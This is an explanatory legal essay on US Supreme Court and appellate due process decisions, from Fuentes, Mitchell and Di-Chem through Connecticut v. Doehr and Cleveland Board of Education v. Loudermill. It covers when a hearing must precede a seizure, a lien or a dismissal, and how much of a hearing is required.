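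The creditors met none of these conditions. They were pursuing private gain, and neither state limited seizures to buyers who seemed likely to hide or destroy the goods. No official checked whether the creditors' claims had any basis. Stewart added that the ordinary cost of hearings did not justify skipping them, and he expected that many buyers with no real defense would not ask for one. A state could still let a creditor take goods before the final judgment if it first held a hearing on whether the creditor's claim was probably valid.

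### White's dissent

Justice Byron White, joined by Chief Justice Burger and Justice Harry Blackmun, thought the seller's interest deserved as much attention as the buyer's. Until the buyer finishes paying, both have a stake in the goods, and early on the seller's is often larger. If a buyer stops paying for a stove but keeps using it, the stove loses value while the seller waits for a trial. White thought a buyer who wanted to keep the goods in the meantime should at least have to keep paying, to the court if necessary.

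White also doubted that mistaken seizures were common enough to justify a constitutional rule. A seller normally makes more money if the customer finishes paying than if it has to sue, post a bond and take back used furniture, so "dollar-and-cents considerations" discourage false claims. He admitted that he "could be quite wrong" about this.

The facts partly supported him. Fuentes had agreed in the lower court that she was in default when Firestone sued, and that the company had sent her notices for several months. One Pennsylvania couple also admitted that they were behind on their payments. A lower court first ordered officials to return the property taken from Rosa Washington, but withdrew the order after finding her allegations incorrect.

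White's argument works best when the only dispute is whether the buyer has paid. But Fuentes argued that Florida law let her defend herself on the ground that Firestone had failed to repair serious defects in the stove. She could have missed payments and still had a good defense. Sellers also do not always benefit from letting a customer finish paying. *Connecticut v. Doehr and Procedural Due Process Values* (Beale, 1994) quotes a legal aid brief describing how an unscrupulous merchant could wait until a customer had paid most of the debt, repossess the goods over a minor default, resell them and sue for any shortfall. Washington's former husband was not a seller, so he had no customer to keep.

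White also objected that the decision would accomplish little and might make credit scarcer or more expensive. Sellers could give a few days' notice, hold a brief hearing and take the goods anyway, or they could write clearer waivers into their contracts. Stewart agreed that many hearings would be simple and that many buyers would not request one. He thought this meant the rule would impose little burden, while White thought it made the rule hardly worth having. Neither had figures on how often sellers seized goods by mistake or how much a hearing would add to the price of credit.

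Sellers could also avoid the courts altogether. The commercial code that most states had adopted let them repossess goods after a default if they could do so without a breach of the peace. As Beale explains, such self-help falls outside the Due Process Clause because no state official takes part. The Supreme Court applied the same principle in *Flagg Bros. v. Brooks* (1978), which concerned a warehouse's sale of a customer's stored belongings. A strict rule for sheriffs can therefore encourage creditors to repossess goods themselves, which may leave buyers with less protection.

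### Why Louisiana's procedure survived

Two years after *Fuentes*, the Court heard a case with similar facts. Lawrence Mitchell had bought a refrigerator, a range, a stereo and a washing machine from the W. T. Grant Company in New Orleans. On February 2, 1972, Grant sued him for an overdue balance of $574.17 and asked for a writ of sequestration, an order to hold disputed property until the lawsuit ends. A judge signed the writ without notifying Mitchell, on condition that Grant post a $1,125 bond, and a constable took the goods.

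In *Mitchell v. W. T. Grant Co.* (1974), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the seizure by five votes to four. White now wrote for the majority, made up of the three *Fuentes* dissenters and the two justices who had not taken part in that case.

White began with Grant's own interest in the goods. Louisiana gave it a vendor's lien, a right to have the goods sold to pay the debt. Their value as security fell as Mitchell used them, and Grant would lose the lien if he transferred them to someone else. Advance notice could prompt a dishonest buyer to make such a transfer. Grant's bond also protected Mitchell if the seizure proved wrongful, while Mitchell had offered nothing to protect Grant.

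The procedure also made mistakes less likely than the Florida and Pennsylvania procedures did. In New Orleans only a judge could issue the writ, and the creditor had to swear to specific facts. White thought documents could easily show whether there was a debt, a lien and a missed payment. The buyer could demand a hearing immediately after the seizure, and the creditor then had to prove its grounds for the writ or lose it. If the creditor failed, the court could award the buyer legal fees and damages, including for humiliation.

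Stewart dissented, arguing that the case was the same as *Fuentes*. He said a creditor could meet Louisiana's requirements by filling in a standard form, and a judge who heard only one side could do little more than check that the form was complete. Elsewhere in Louisiana, a clerk did this check. He also saw no difference in the issues, because the sellers in *Fuentes* had to show a right to the goods and a default too.

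Stewart was more persuasive about the form and the issues than about the later hearing. In Florida a buyer had to wait for the trial, and in Pennsylvania she had to start the proceedings herself. On March 3 Mitchell asked the court to cancel the writ. The court heard him on March 14 and ruled against him two days later. Such a quick hearing cannot prevent the seizure, but it limits how long a mistake can last. The party that took the goods also bears the burden of proof at the hearing.

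The justices also disagreed about how to rule without evidence of how prior hearings affected the price of credit. White noted that researchers were still debating how much the hearings would cost borrowers, and took this as a reason not to impose an inflexible constitutional rule. Stewart replied that courts had been applying *Fuentes* for two years and nobody had shown that it had harmed the credit market. He wrote that only the Court's membership had changed since that decision.

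### A company's bank account

On August 20, 1971, Di-Chem sued North Georgia Finishing for $51,279.17 that it said it was owed for goods sold and delivered. Its president swore that day that Di-Chem had "reason to apprehend the loss of said sum or some part thereof", but did not say why. Di-Chem posted a bond for double the debt, and a court clerk issued a garnishment to North Georgia Finishing's bank. North Georgia Finishing freed its account three days later by posting its own bond.

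The Georgia Supreme Court upheld the garnishment. It read *Sniadach* as an exception for wages, which left creditors free to freeze other property before trial. In *North Georgia Finishing v. Di-Chem* (1975), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed 6–3, in another opinion by White. He relied on *Fuentes* and said Georgia's law lacked the safeguards that had led the Court to uphold Louisiana's.

| | Florida (*Fuentes*) | Louisiana (*Mitchell*) | Georgia (*Di-Chem*) |
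|---|---|---|---|
| Who issued the order | Clerk | Judge | Clerk |
| What the creditor had to state | A bare claim to the goods | Specific facts | The amount owed and a fear of losing it |
| Creditor's bond | At least double the goods' value | An amount the judge set | At least double the debt |
| Hearing after the seizure | At the trial | Immediately, on request | No early hearing |
| Creditor's existing interest in the property | Title | Lien | None |
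| Ruling | Struck down | Upheld | Struck down |

Di-Chem argued that the earlier cases protected consumers who had signed one-sided contracts and might suffer lasting harm without household goods. It said this dispute was between two businesses with equal bargaining power, and that a double bond would cover any loss. White agreed that a consumer was more likely than a corporation to suffer irreparable harm. But he thought the risk to a corporation was large enough to require some protection against a mistaken seizure, and he refused to distinguish among kinds of property.

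He did not say what irreparable harm a company would suffer. A company with a frozen account might not be able to pay its staff or suppliers, and could lose business that a later award of damages would not restore. North Georgia Finishing avoided most of this by posting a bond quickly, so the ruling did not depend on proof that it had suffered such harm.

*Di-Chem* limits how far the government can rely on Brennan's remark in *Goldberg* about the blacklisted contractor. After *Di-Chem*, a company does not have to be close to ruin to have a due process claim against a temporary loss. An AI developer could cite the case if the government argued that the remedy for a commercial loss can always come later. But the case alone would not establish that the developer must have a hearing *before* an order takes effect, because White also criticized Georgia's procedure for lacking a judge, a detailed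 statement of facts and an early hearing afterwards.

Powell, who agreed with the result but not with White's opinion, thought a prior hearing would defeat the purpose of garnishment, because a debtor can empty a bank account almost immediately. He would have required the creditor to post security and give a neutral officer specific reasons to fear that the money would disappear. The debtor should then get a prompt hearing before a judge, with the burden of proof on the creditor. Di-Chem might have been able to give such reasons. North Georgia Finishing had already pledged its land and other tangible property in Georgia to other lenders, so the bank accounts may have been the only assets left to collect from. But Di-Chem's president did not mention this in his sworn statement, and Georgia did not require him to.

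### What remained of *Fuentes*

In *Mitchell*, Powell wrote that the Court was overruling *Fuentes* in part, and Stewart accused the Court of overruling it altogether. When White relied on *Fuentes* a year later in *Di-Chem*, Stewart joked that his own report of its "demise" had been exaggerated. In his *Di-Chem* dissent, Blackmun blamed the confusion on letting a "bobtailed Court" settle a constitutional question by four votes to three when two new justices were available to rehear the case. He also complained that states with slightly different laws now had no standard for judging whether those laws were valid.

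Commentators had the same difficulty. Berger concluded in *Due Process and Prejudgment Creditors' Remedies* that *Mitchell* had kept the philosophy of the earlier cases but left courts to decide case by case whether a summary seizure was valid. Of the other writers Beale surveys, some thought *Mitchell* had confined *Fuentes* to its facts, and others tried to treat the danger to Grant's lien as one of Stewart's extraordinary situations. Stewart had rejected that last reading because it would make every installment seller in Louisiana an exception.

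Much of *Fuentes* survived. A temporary loss still counts as a deprivation, and due process still protects property that its owner could live without. A state cannot let a creditor seize goods through a clerk on a bare assertion and a bond, with no further safeguard until trial. But the Court no longer required a prior hearing in every case outside the extraordinary situations. A state could now sometimes substitute a judge's review of specific facts and a prompt later hearing, at least when the creditor already had an interest in the goods.

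These cases also influenced the law on what government must do when it acts for itself. In *Doehr*, the U.S. Supreme Court said it had drawn on its prejudgment remedy decisions when it set out the *Mathews* factors. Grant, the creditor in *Mitchell*, had a lien on the goods it seized. Di-Chem had no existing claim to the bank account, but it had used a procedure with few safeguards. After those two cases, the Court had still not decided whether better safeguards would be enough to let a private creditor seize property before a hearing when the creditor had no existing interest in it.

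## Why did a lien on a house require a hearing?

On March 15, 1988, John DiGiovanni asked a Connecticut court for a $75,000 attachment on Brian Doehr's home in Meriden. An attachment is a lien that holds a defendant's property as security for whatever the plaintiff may win. DiGiovanni was about to sue Doehr for assault and battery over a fight two days earlier. The suit did not involve the house, and DiGiovanni had no existing interest in any of Doehr's property. *Connecticut v. Doehr* (1991) therefore raised the question that the creditor cases had left open.

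DiGiovanni supported his request with an affidavit, or sworn statement, of five one-sentence paragraphs. He swore that the facts in his complaint were true, that Doehr had assaulted him "willfully, wantonly and maliciously", that the assault had broken his left wrist and bruised his right eye, and that he had paid for medical care. In the last sentence he gave his opinion that these facts showed probable cause to expect a judgment in his favor. A judge agreed on March 17, and the sheriff attached the house four days later. Doehr heard about the attachment only after it had happened.

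Connecticut's procedure protected owners better than those the Supreme Court had struck down in *Fuentes* and *Di-Chem*. A judge issued the order, and the owner could ask for an "expeditious" hearing afterwards, at which the plaintiff had to show probable cause again. The owner could also appeal, and could collect double damages if the plaintiff had sued without probable cause. Instead of asking for this hearing, Doehr sued in federal court, arguing that the state should have heard him before allowing the lien. He lost in the trial court but won 2–1 in *Pinsky v. Duncan* (1990) at the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Connecticut. The Supreme Court unanimously affirmed.

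### What Doehr lost while living in the house

Justice White, writing for the U.S. Supreme Court, listed the ways an attachment ordinarily harms a homeowner. It clouds the title, which makes the house harder to sell because a buyer cannot be sure of getting it free of other people's claims. It damages the owner's credit rating and makes a second mortgage or home equity loan harder to get. Some mortgages also have an "insecurity clause" that applies when someone else gains a claim on the house. Under such a clause, an attachment can put the mortgage in technical default, and an owner who has made every payment could face foreclosure.

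The state did not deny any of this. It replied that losing wages or furniture was worse. White agreed, but said the Court had never limited due process to such extreme losses.

Judge Jon Newman, who dissented in the Second Circuit, made the best case for the state. He accepted that the attachment was a deprivation, but thought it too slight to require a hearing first. It lowered the market value of the house for the few days until a hearing, and an owner who did not plan to sell the house or borrow against it then lost nothing. Nothing suggested that Doehr planned to do either, and if he had, he could have asked the court to accept a bond in place of the lien.

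Newman was right about the evidence in Doehr's case, but Connecticut used the procedure often. Doehr's lawyer, Joanne Faulkner, cited the state attorney general's estimate of 300 to 400 real estate attachments a week, according to the transcript of the oral argument in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Connecticut and John F. DiGiovanni v. Brian K. Doehr* (1991). At that rate, some owners would be in the middle of a sale or a loan application. She also said that an attachment stayed on a credit record for seven years and weakened the owner's position in settlement talks.

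The two sides also disagreed about how soon Doehr could have had the later hearing. Faulkner said court rules had kept him from filing any motion for about a month, while the state said he could have had a hearing within a week or two. White assumed the state was right and still found the procedure inadequate, since a later hearing "would not cure the temporary deprivation that an earlier hearing might have prevented".

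Chief Justice William Rehnquist agreed with the result, but wrote separately that it "breaks new ground". In all four creditor cases, the debtor had lost the use of the property. As recently as 1928, Justice Holmes had written for a unanimous Court that "nothing is more common" than letting people who say they are creditors obtain a lien in advance. Rehnquist was persuaded by the way land is bought and sold. Every state keeps detailed title records, so a creditor can greatly reduce what a house is worth to its owner without entering it.

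Not every financial loss counts as a partial deprivation. In a case brought by General Electric, the D.C. Circuit (2010), a federal appeals court in Washington, considered orders from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to clean up hazardous waste. The company argued that merely issuing such an order could lower its share price, harm its brand and raise its borrowing costs. The court held that due process did not protect against these losses because they came from the market's reaction, not the order. The distinction is a fine one, since a homeowner's credit rating also depends on how lenders react, but an attachment also gives someone else a legal claim on the house. A company that relies on *Doehr* needs to show a similar legal burden on its property, not just a fall in its share price.

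### Whose interest weighs against the owner's

The third *Mathews* factor, the government's interest, fits cases where an agency stops a benefit. In a dispute between two private people, the delay and expense of a hearing fall mainly on the plaintiff who wants the lien. White therefore gave "principal attention" to the plaintiff's interest and treated the government's as secondary.

DiGiovanni's interest was small. He wanted to be sure of collecting if he won, but he had not alleged that Doehr was about to sell the house, mortgage it or do anything else to put it out of reach. The state's interest in protecting his rights could not be greater than the rights themselves. White added that the state could hardly object to the cost of a hearing before the lien when it said it already offered one immediately after.

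But a state that holds hearings only for owners who object will hold fewer than one that must hold a hearing before every attachment, which is why cost mattered so much in *Mathews*. Faulkner had a better answer. Once a lawsuit had begun, a Connecticut defendant who wanted to attach the *plaintiff's* property first had to give notice and a chance to be heard, so the state's courts were already holding hearings of this kind.

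### What a judge can learn from one side

Connecticut let a judge order an attachment on "probable cause to sustain the validity of the plaintiff's claim". Nobody could say for certain what that meant, so White tested three readings and found the risk of error too high under each:

- If the plaintiff only had to believe in good faith that he would win, a judge could attach a house for someone who was sincere but had no legal claim at all.
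- If the complaint only had to be well pleaded, meaning that it described a wrong for which the law gives a remedy, a judge could attach a house on the strength of facts that the owner would dispute and might disprove.
- If the plaintiff had to be likely to win, the judge could not make a realistic estimate from a few conclusions written by one side.

The state's lawyer, Henry Cohn, began by defending the third reading. Under questioning, he conceded that the judge did not check whether the plaintiff was telling the truth. One justice replied that the judge was then finding only that "if he isn't a liar he'll win". Cohn also conceded that nothing in the affidavit explained the figure of $75,000. DiGiovanni's complaint asked for $15,000, which Cohn described as a minimum. The main detail it added about the fight was that Doehr had used his fists.

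A longer affidavit would not have solved the problem. DiGiovanni could have attached X-rays to prove that his wrist was broken, but the X-rays would not have shown who started the fight or whether Doehr was defending himself. A justice asked Faulkner whether an affidavit "sworn to by 20 bishops" would be enough without a prior hearing, and she said it would not. White likewise wrote that even a detailed affidavit would give the judge only the plaintiff's version.

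A debt is different, as the Court had noted in *Mitchell*, because a contract and a record of payments can usually prove it.

The lawsuit over the fight ended in 1992, when a jury found for DiGiovanni on a negligence claim he had added later but held him 40 percent responsible, according to the Second Circuit's *Pinsky v. Duncan* (1996). The verdict was for $5,600, of which he recovered $3,422.34 plus costs. The judge had allowed a lien on Doehr's house for about 22 times that amount. One case cannot show how often such orders were wrong, and since DiGiovanni did win something, a judge who heard both sides in 1988 might still have allowed a smaller lien. But Doehr could have challenged the size of the lien at a prior hearing.

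### What would have changed the result

White said that a "properly supported claim" that Doehr was about to transfer or encumber his house would have been an exigent circumstance, which would have let DiGiovanni attach the house first and have a hearing later. Evidence that Doehr was signing the house over to a relative, for example, might have supported such a claim.

Connecticut already required evidence like this to attach movable property without a hearing, but not to attach land. For movable property, the plaintiff had to show a reasonable likelihood that the owner was hiding, removing or fraudulently disposing of assets, had said he could not pay his debts, or met a similar condition.

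In a survey at the end of his opinion, Justice White counted 46 states that required a prior hearing, a showing of exigent circumstances or both before an attachment. Only Connecticut, Rhode Island and Washington sometimes allowed an attachment with neither, and Pennsylvania had no attachment procedure. English and American courts had traditionally allowed attachments without a prior hearing, but usually only for creditors and only against defendants who were putting their assets out of reach.

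The result might also have been different if DiGiovanni had already had an interest in the house. Rehnquist gave the example of a mechanic's lien, which secures payment for people who have worked on a building or supplied materials for it. A builder cannot take back the labor or the bricks, so the lien may be the only practical way to get paid. He also distinguished the *lis pendens*, a notice in the land records that warns possible buyers that someone is suing over a claim to that particular property.

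Two years later, the Second Circuit's *Shaumyan v. O'Neill* (1993) upheld the same Connecticut statute in a case about home repairs. The Shaumyans had hired Sidetex to paint their house and install siding and storm windows for $14,800. After they complained about the storm windows, Sidetex replaced them for another $1,800. The Shaumyans then refused to pay the remaining $5,700, and a judge attached their home for $6,300 without hearing them. The court found the harm to the owners the same as in *Doehr*, but distinguished the case because the debt was a fixed sum under a written contract and Sidetex could have claimed a mechanic's lien for its work.

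The ruling shows how much the need for a hearing depends on the kind of fact in dispute, but it may overstate what documents can prove. The contract showed what the Shaumyans had agreed to pay, but not whether the windows were any good. On that question, the judge had only the sworn word of Sidetex's president that the couple had no defense. Sidetex later won the full $5,700, so the lien was roughly accurate. But a homeowner with a better complaint about the work would have been in the same position as Doehr.

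### Should the plaintiff also post a bond?

Connecticut did not require DiGiovanni to post a bond. White thought due process generally required a bond in addition to a hearing or a showing of exigent circumstances. Only Justices Thurgood Marshall, John Paul Stevens and Sandra Day O'Connor joined this part of his opinion, so it was not part of the Court's ruling.

White's main reason was that a preliminary hearing can produce only "an educated prediction as to who will win". Faulkner had told the Court that a case like this took four to seven years to reach trial in Connecticut. So an owner could lose at the preliminary hearing, live with the lien for years and then win at trial.

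The state answered that such an owner could sue for double damages. White found gaps in that remedy. The owner had to wait until the first case ended and got nothing if it settled, which gave plaintiffs a reason to use attachments to force settlements. A plaintiff had a complete defense if his lawyer had advised him that he had probable cause, even when the advice was wrong. And the plaintiff might be unable to pay an award.

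The four justices concluded that a bond could not replace the hearing, because some losses are hard to repair with money. An owner who misses a buyer cannot recreate the sale years later. White also mentioned a parent who needs a home equity loan for a child's education, and an entrepreneur whose plans depend on a good credit rating. States also usually set the bond at one or two times the plaintiff's claim, an amount that "bear[s] no relation" to what the owner might lose. White's objection goes further than Stewart's doubts about bonds in *Fuentes*, since it applies even when the bond pays out in full.

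Rehnquist, joined by Blackmun, thought the discussion of bonds unnecessary and too vague to be useful. White had not said how large the bond should be, or whether a plaintiff would forfeit it simply by losing or only by acting in bad faith. Rehnquist found "exigent circumstances" equally vague, because some states applied the term whenever the defendant lived elsewhere. He worried that title insurers, who must decide whether a lien is valid, could not safely ignore the Court's passing remarks. Justice Antonin Scalia also declined to join White's discussion of bonds. He agreed to apply *Mathews* because this kind of attachment was not a recognized procedure at common law.

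Newman had raised a more basic objection in the Second Circuit. Due process, he wrote, is the procedure the Constitution requires before certain actions, "not a guaranty of damage remedies for wrongful action". His reading of the clause is hard to rebut, because a bond does little to help a judge decide who is right. In 1993 the Second Circuit held that Sidetex did not need to post a bond, partly because the risk of error was so low.

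Doehr's experience supports White on the practical point. His lawyer asked six times in 1990 and 1991 for the attachment to be released, but DiGiovanni released it only on July 30, 1991, after the Supreme Court ruled. Doehr was still seeking damages in 1996, when the Second Circuit told him he would have to prove that DiGiovanni acted with malice and without probable cause. The court called this a "difficult burden" and sent the case back to the trial court. A bond with clear terms might have spared him much of this.

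### When the government files the lien

Later in 1991, the First Circuit applied *Doehr* in *Reardon v. United States* to a lien that a federal agency had filed in its own favor. Paul and John Reardon owned land in Norwood, Massachusetts, next to an electrical equipment plant. In 1983 the EPA found toxic chemicals on both properties and removed 518 tons of soil. In March 1989 it filed a lien on every parcel the Reardons still owned to secure the cost of the cleanup, and told them five days later.

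The Reardons said they were innocent owners who owed nothing, and that the cleanup had not affected some of the parcels. Federal law did not let them argue either point until the EPA sued them for the money, which could take years. The lien also had no fixed amount. The EPA offered to settle for $336,709, but said this did not limit what the Reardons might owe, and it later chose a long-term cleanup of the two sites that it expected to cost $16.1 million. A buyer or lender therefore had to assume that the government might claim the full value of the land.

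The appeals court in Boston held that the lien provisions violated due process. It thought some of the facts were simple, such as who owned the land and whether it was contaminated, but others were not. The EPA's own brief described the question of whether an owner had taken due care as "extremely fact-intensive". The public danger was a reason to remove the soil quickly, but it did little to justify imposing the lien without a hearing, because the lien only secured repayment. The court noted that letting a judge review the lien would not directly delay a cleanup.

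## How much of a hearing must come before a dismissal?

The lien cases were mainly about whether a hearing had to come first. In *Cleveland Board of Education v. Loudermill* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court considered how much of a hearing two school employees should have had before they were dismissed, given that state law provided a full hearing afterwards.

The Cleveland Board of Education hired James Loudermill as a security guard in 1979. He stated on his application that he had no felony convictions. Eleven months later, a routine check of his records turned up a 1968 conviction for grand larceny. On November 3, 1980, the board's business manager told him by letter that he had lost his job for dishonesty on the form. The letter did not invite him to explain, and the board formally approved the dismissal ten days later.

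Loudermill appealed to the city's civil service commission, and a referee heard him in January 1981. He said he had thought the conviction was for a misdemeanor, which was plausible because he had received only a fine and a suspended six-month sentence. The referee recommended reinstating him. The full commission heard further argument in July and upheld the dismissal. His lawyers received the result by mail in late August, a little over nine months after he appealed.

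Richard Donnelly repaired buses for the school board in Parma, Ohio. The board fired him in August 1977 after he failed an eye examination and did not accept its offer of a second one. At oral argument in *Cleveland Board of Education v. James Loudermill* (1984), his lawyer, Robert Fertel, said that the examination tested whether Donnelly could drive a bus, which was not his job, and that another employee who had failed it was still working. After a long dispute over whether Donnelly had appealed in time, the Parma commission reinstated him without back pay.

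Ohio law let public employers dismiss both men only for reasons such as incompetence, dishonesty or neglect of duty. Under *Roth*, that gave them a property interest in their jobs. The Cleveland board argued that Loudermill had no such interest because he had lied to get hired. Justice White, writing for the majority, replied that this argument assumed Loudermill had lied, which was in dispute. He added that the board could not escape its duties by recasting its reason for firing Loudermill as a reason not to have hired him.

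### "The bitter with the sweet"

The Parma board argued, more ambitiously, that the two men had a right to their jobs only on the terms of the Ohio statute that protected those jobs. Under that statute, the employer had to give its reasons for a dismissal in writing, and the employee then had ten days to appeal for a hearing. The board said the men had received everything the statute required. A trial court at first accepted this argument and threw out both cases.

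The U.S. Supreme Court considered this question in *Arnett v. Kennedy* (1974). Wayne Kennedy worked in Chicago for the Office of Economic Opportunity, a federal antipoverty agency, which dismissed him for allegedly making recklessly false and defamatory statements about other employees. Before his dismissal, he could inspect the material behind the charges and reply to them, but he sued instead of answering their substance. Under the regulations, he could get a trial-type hearing only after his removal, with full back pay if he won, according to Ballotpedia's *Arnett v. Kennedy*.

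Justice Rehnquist, writing for three justices, thought this was all that Kennedy could demand. Congress had protected him from removal without cause, but only through the procedures in the same law. An employee who accepted the protection had to "take the bitter with the sweet". Karst's *Arnett v. Kennedy* describes how the votes divided. Six justices held that Kennedy had no right to a full hearing before dismissal, but a different group of six rejected Rehnquist's theory. The three justices in both groups thought that the Constitution set the minimum procedure and that Kennedy's had met it.

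In *Loudermill*, White said the Court was removing any remaining doubt by rejecting the theory that a state could define property by the procedure for taking it away. Under that theory, the Due Process Clause would be "a mere tautology", because people would be due whatever process the state had chosen to give them. Ohio did not have to give its employees job protection, but once it did, it could not set the minimum procedure for ending it.

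Rehnquist was the only justice to dissent from the ruling that the two men should have had a chance to respond. Under *Roth*, courts looked to state law to determine what property a person has. He wrote that Ohio had granted these jobs and limited them "in one legislative breath", yet the majority relied on one paragraph of the statute and refused to be bound by the next. He had argued in *Arnett* that Congress wanted to give employees some new job security without making dismissals too cumbersome, and he saw no reason to enforce only the part of such a compromise that protected employees.

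He also objected to weighing interests case by case. He called the result in *Loudermill* "quite unobjectionable", but the reasoning "devoid of any principles which will either instruct or endure". The Court had played down the loss of disability benefits in *Mathews* by pointing out that a worker could go on welfare, but in *Loudermill* it stressed how much a dismissed employee stood to lose and did not mention welfare. It had required a trial-type hearing in *Goldberg*, nothing beyond the existing procedure in *Mathews*, and a chance to respond in *Loudermill*.

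Rehnquist was right that these results are hard to predict from the *Mathews* factors alone. His rule would be much easier to apply, but under it a legislature could promise that nobody would lose a job without good cause and then let a supervisor decide in secret whether there was cause. Few employees could rely on such a promise. The same reasoning could have defeated the welfare recipients in *Goldberg*, since New York's rules already set a procedure for ending their payments.

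### The minimum before dismissal

The Court held that before dismissing an employee with job protection, a public employer must provide:

- oral or written notice of the charges;
- an explanation of the employer's evidence;
- an opportunity for the employee to give his side of the story, in person or in writing.

White reached this result by weighing the *Mathews* factors. Losing a job deprives people of their livelihood, and the reason for the dismissal can make it hard to find another. Dismissals often involve disputed facts, so hearing from the employee will probably prevent some mistakes. A short delay does the employer little harm, because the employee keeps working in the meantime and the employer avoids training a replacement who may not be needed. But the government also has an interest in removing bad employees quickly, and White thought requiring more than these three steps would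 intrude too much on that interest.

White described the prior hearing as "an initial check against mistaken decisions". The employer only had to establish reasonable grounds to believe that the charges were true and supported dismissal. A later hearing could settle whether the dismissal was right. White said that the ruling depended partly on Ohio's provision for a full hearing after dismissal, so an employer that offered no later hearing could not assume that these three steps were enough.

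The minimum is much smaller than the one the Court set for welfare:

| *Goldberg*, before welfare stops | *Loudermill*, before dismissal |
|---|---|
| Timely notice with detailed reasons | Oral or written notice of the charges |
| Evidence and arguments presented orally | The employee's side of the story, orally or in writing |
| Confronting and cross-examining adverse witnesses | An explanation of the employer's evidence |
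| Permission to bring a lawyer | Not on the list |
| A decision based only on the legal rules and the hearing evidence | Reasonable grounds to believe the charges |
| A statement of reasons and evidence | Not on the list |
| An impartial decision maker | Not on the list |

In *Goldberg*, the Court found New York's procedure of a letter and a written reply inadequate, but that procedure would come close to meeting the *Loudermill* standard. Justice White said only that *Goldberg* had involved "significantly different considerations", presumably the welfare recipients' more desperate need.

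### Why courts treat process as a scale

The idea that a hearing can have more or fewer parts owes much to *Some Kind of Hearing* (1975), an article by Henry Friendly, a federal appeals judge in New York. In *Administrative Law and the Legacy of Henry J. Friendly* (1999), Randolph, a judge who had clerked for Friendly, traces the article to Friendly's immediate alarm at *Goldberg*. New York City ended about 240,000 AFDC cases a year and reduced benefits in about as many more, and Friendly wondered whether the same hearings would spread to unemployment claims, prisons and schools.

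Courts at the time tended to reason by analogy. If due process required cross-examination before a welfare cutoff, a lawyer could ask why a school suspension did not require it too. Friendly suggested asking what *kind* of hearing each case needed. He ranked the elements of a fair hearing by importance and government actions by seriousness. The more serious the action, the more of the elements a person should get.

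His first list, as Ballotpedia reproduces it, begins with:

1. an unbiased tribunal;
2. notice of the proposed action and the grounds for it;
3. an opportunity to argue against it;
4. the right to present evidence, including witnesses;
5. the right to know the opposing evidence;
6. the right to cross-examine adverse witnesses.

Friendly thought lawyers overrated cross-examination. He noted that most of the world's legal systems had not adopted it, though lawyers liked to call it the greatest engine ever invented for discovering the truth. He also doubted that someone claiming disability benefits could do much by questioning a neurosurgeon. In ranking government actions, he gave more weight to "losing what one has" than to "not getting what one wants", so he considered revoking a license more serious than refusing to grant one.

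Cost was the other reason for a scale. The warning in *Mathews* that prior hearings might take money "out of the pockets of the deserving" came from Friendly's article. Lawrence's *Procedural Triage* describes a rationing problem in which agencies have too many claims to give each one a full hearing, so they often give everyone the same second-best version.

*Loudermill* fits the scale fairly well. Its minimum is roughly the second, third and fifth items on Friendly's list, and White cited the article for the importance of letting a person argue against the proposed action. But the Court did not require the unbiased tribunal that Friendly put first. The boards' lawyer, James Wyman, said at oral argument that the school board would probably have considered Loudermill's reply itself. Fertel wanted someone impartial to make the first decision too. The omission is easier to defend when an independent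 commission will hear the case later, but it means that an employee may have to persuade the same people who proposed to fire him.

The scale also does not remove Rehnquist's complaint, since judges still have to decide how serious each loss is.

### What a reply can add when the facts are clear

Wyman told the Court that a prior hearing would have been pointless because the Cleveland board had the court record of the conviction and the application form. He argued that Loudermill could only have said he misunderstood the law, which would have been "begging for clemency" rather than challenging the facts.

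One justice asked whether anyone had checked with Loudermill that he was the man in the court record, and Wyman could not say. Loudermill was that man, but the board had dismissed him for dishonesty, and the two documents could not show what he believed when he filled in the form. An X-ray in *Doehr* would have left the same kind of gap in the evidence.

White also said that a reply is useful even when nobody disputes the facts, because dismissal may still not be the appropriate response. Loudermill could have pointed out that the conviction was more than a decade old and that his work had been satisfactory. The board had the power to keep him or suspend him instead. A justice suggested to Wyman that the board might be able to grant clemency, but that clemency would not be a legally sufficient ground for an appeal to the commission. Wyman replied that the board would have made the same decision.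 Wyman may have been right, but the referee who heard Loudermill in person wanted to reinstate him.

White set two limits in a footnote. His reasoning does not extend to entirely discretionary decisions. A person also cannot demand a hearing just to ask an official to ignore a legal requirement, which is why the driver in *Dixon v. Love* lost. The reasoning covers cases where the law protects the job but leaves the employer a choice about whether to end it.

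An employee had a right to a prior hearing even without proving that it would have changed the result. It was less clear what the employee could recover if the hearing would have made no difference. When a justice asked whether the remedy might be "a peppercorn, or a penny", Wyman said it probably would be. Fertel thought Loudermill could claim damages for the denial of due process itself. The Court sent both cases back without deciding the question.

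### Suspension with pay

An employer may have good reason not to keep someone at work for even a few more days. White wrote that an employer who saw a significant hazard in doing so could suspend the employee with pay. A school could then remove a guard from its buildings immediately and hear his side while he was at home. Continued pay prevents most of the financial harm while the employer decides.

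Continued pay is an important part of this solution. One justice observed that it made little difference to Loudermill whether the board held the hearing after suspending him without pay or after dismissing him. Wyman agreed, and said the board could have avoided the issue by calling the dismissal an unpaid suspension. The Court did not consider suspensions without pay until *Gilbert v. Homar* (1997).

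White saw no hazard in either case. Donnelly's eye test concerned driving buses, not repairing them. Wyman said it was "very distressful" to find a felon working as a security guard, but the board had not dismissed Loudermill for the felony. Ohio rules also barred discipline for conduct more than two years old.

Rehnquist objected that paid suspension "does less than justice" to a state's finances. If the employee deserved dismissal, the public would be paying him not to work. With a hearing as brief as the one in *Loudermill*, the public might pay only a few days' wages, so the objection is not very strong. It would be much stronger if the employer had to pay until the end of a nine-month appeal.

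### Marshall and Brennan on the wait

Justice Marshall thought that when there was a substantial dispute between witnesses, employees should be able to call their own witnesses and cross-examine the employer's before their pay stopped. At oral argument, Fertel had asked for a full evidentiary hearing, with a chance to respond as his fallback, but the Court treated the chance to respond as all that the two men were seeking.

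Marshall's reason was that a dismissed employee could go without wages for months. Other employers might hesitate to hire him because of the charges, or because he might soon return to his old job. Many states denied unemployment benefits to people dismissed for cause, and an employee might have to spend his savings and sell his possessions before he qualified for welfare. Even an employee who won might not recover the lost wages; Donnelly won but got no back pay. Marshall added that an employer that had to keep paying the employee would have a reason to finish the case quickly. He thought the majority's minimum might be enough if the law guaranteed a full hearing and a ruling within a few days of the dismissal.

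The evidence on hardship was thin. Fertel told the Court that dismissed employees lose their homes, cars and families, but when a justice asked for statistics on families, he had none. Loudermill had lost his house and moved in with his sister, though his divorce came before the dismissal. Still, Marshall's argument does not depend on every employee suffering this much. A wrongly dismissed employee with few savings could be in much the same position as a welfare recipient, but the Court's minimum would give him far less protection.

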